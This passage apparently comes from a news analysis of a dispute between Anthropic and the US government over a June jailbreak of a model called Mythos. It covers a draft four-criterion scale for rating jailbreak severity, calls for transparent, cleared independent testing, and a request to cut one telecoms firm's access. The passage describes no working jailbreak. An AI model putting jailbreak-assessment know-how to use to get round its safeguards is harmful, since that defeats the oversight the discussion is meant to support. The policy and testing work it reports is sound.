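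Anthropic thinks the two sides lacked a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it has begun drafting a scale with four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

By Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak would score very low on the first criterion. An official who feared that the method could unlock more would challenge the score on the second, and testers could then try the method on other tasks. But the scale rates jailbreaks that someone has already found, so she could not use it to judge how likely a worse one is. The scale's drafters sell AI models or the computing services that run them, which gives them a reason to prefer a high threshold for intervention. Anthropic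 has separately promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law to set out a transparent process based on technical facts.

Outside analysts mostly criticised the process. Hersman, who proposed the fusion center, compares the process to an improvised "pickup game". Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, welcomed the resolution but warned of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to Paubox, an email security company. Dozens of security researchers and executives signed an open letter in June asking for AI risk assessments to be handled in an open, scientific and transparent way. Full openness would be difficult because publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers. Independent testers with security clearance could have examined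 the report without publishing it.

With such an arrangement, the government and Anthropic could probably have quickly settled whether weaker models could do the same tasks. Testers would only have had to give those tasks to GPT-5.5 and the others while both sides watched. If the weaker models had succeeded, officials would have had to defend the order on other grounds, such as the chance of a worse jailbreak or their suspicions about China. They might still have issued it, because the test would not have settled how much risk to accept from a model as capable as Mythos.

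Sharing the suspicion about China might have allowed a narrower response. Weeks before the June order, the government had asked Anthropic to cut off one telecoms company's access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that it complied quickly, and the other customers kept their access.
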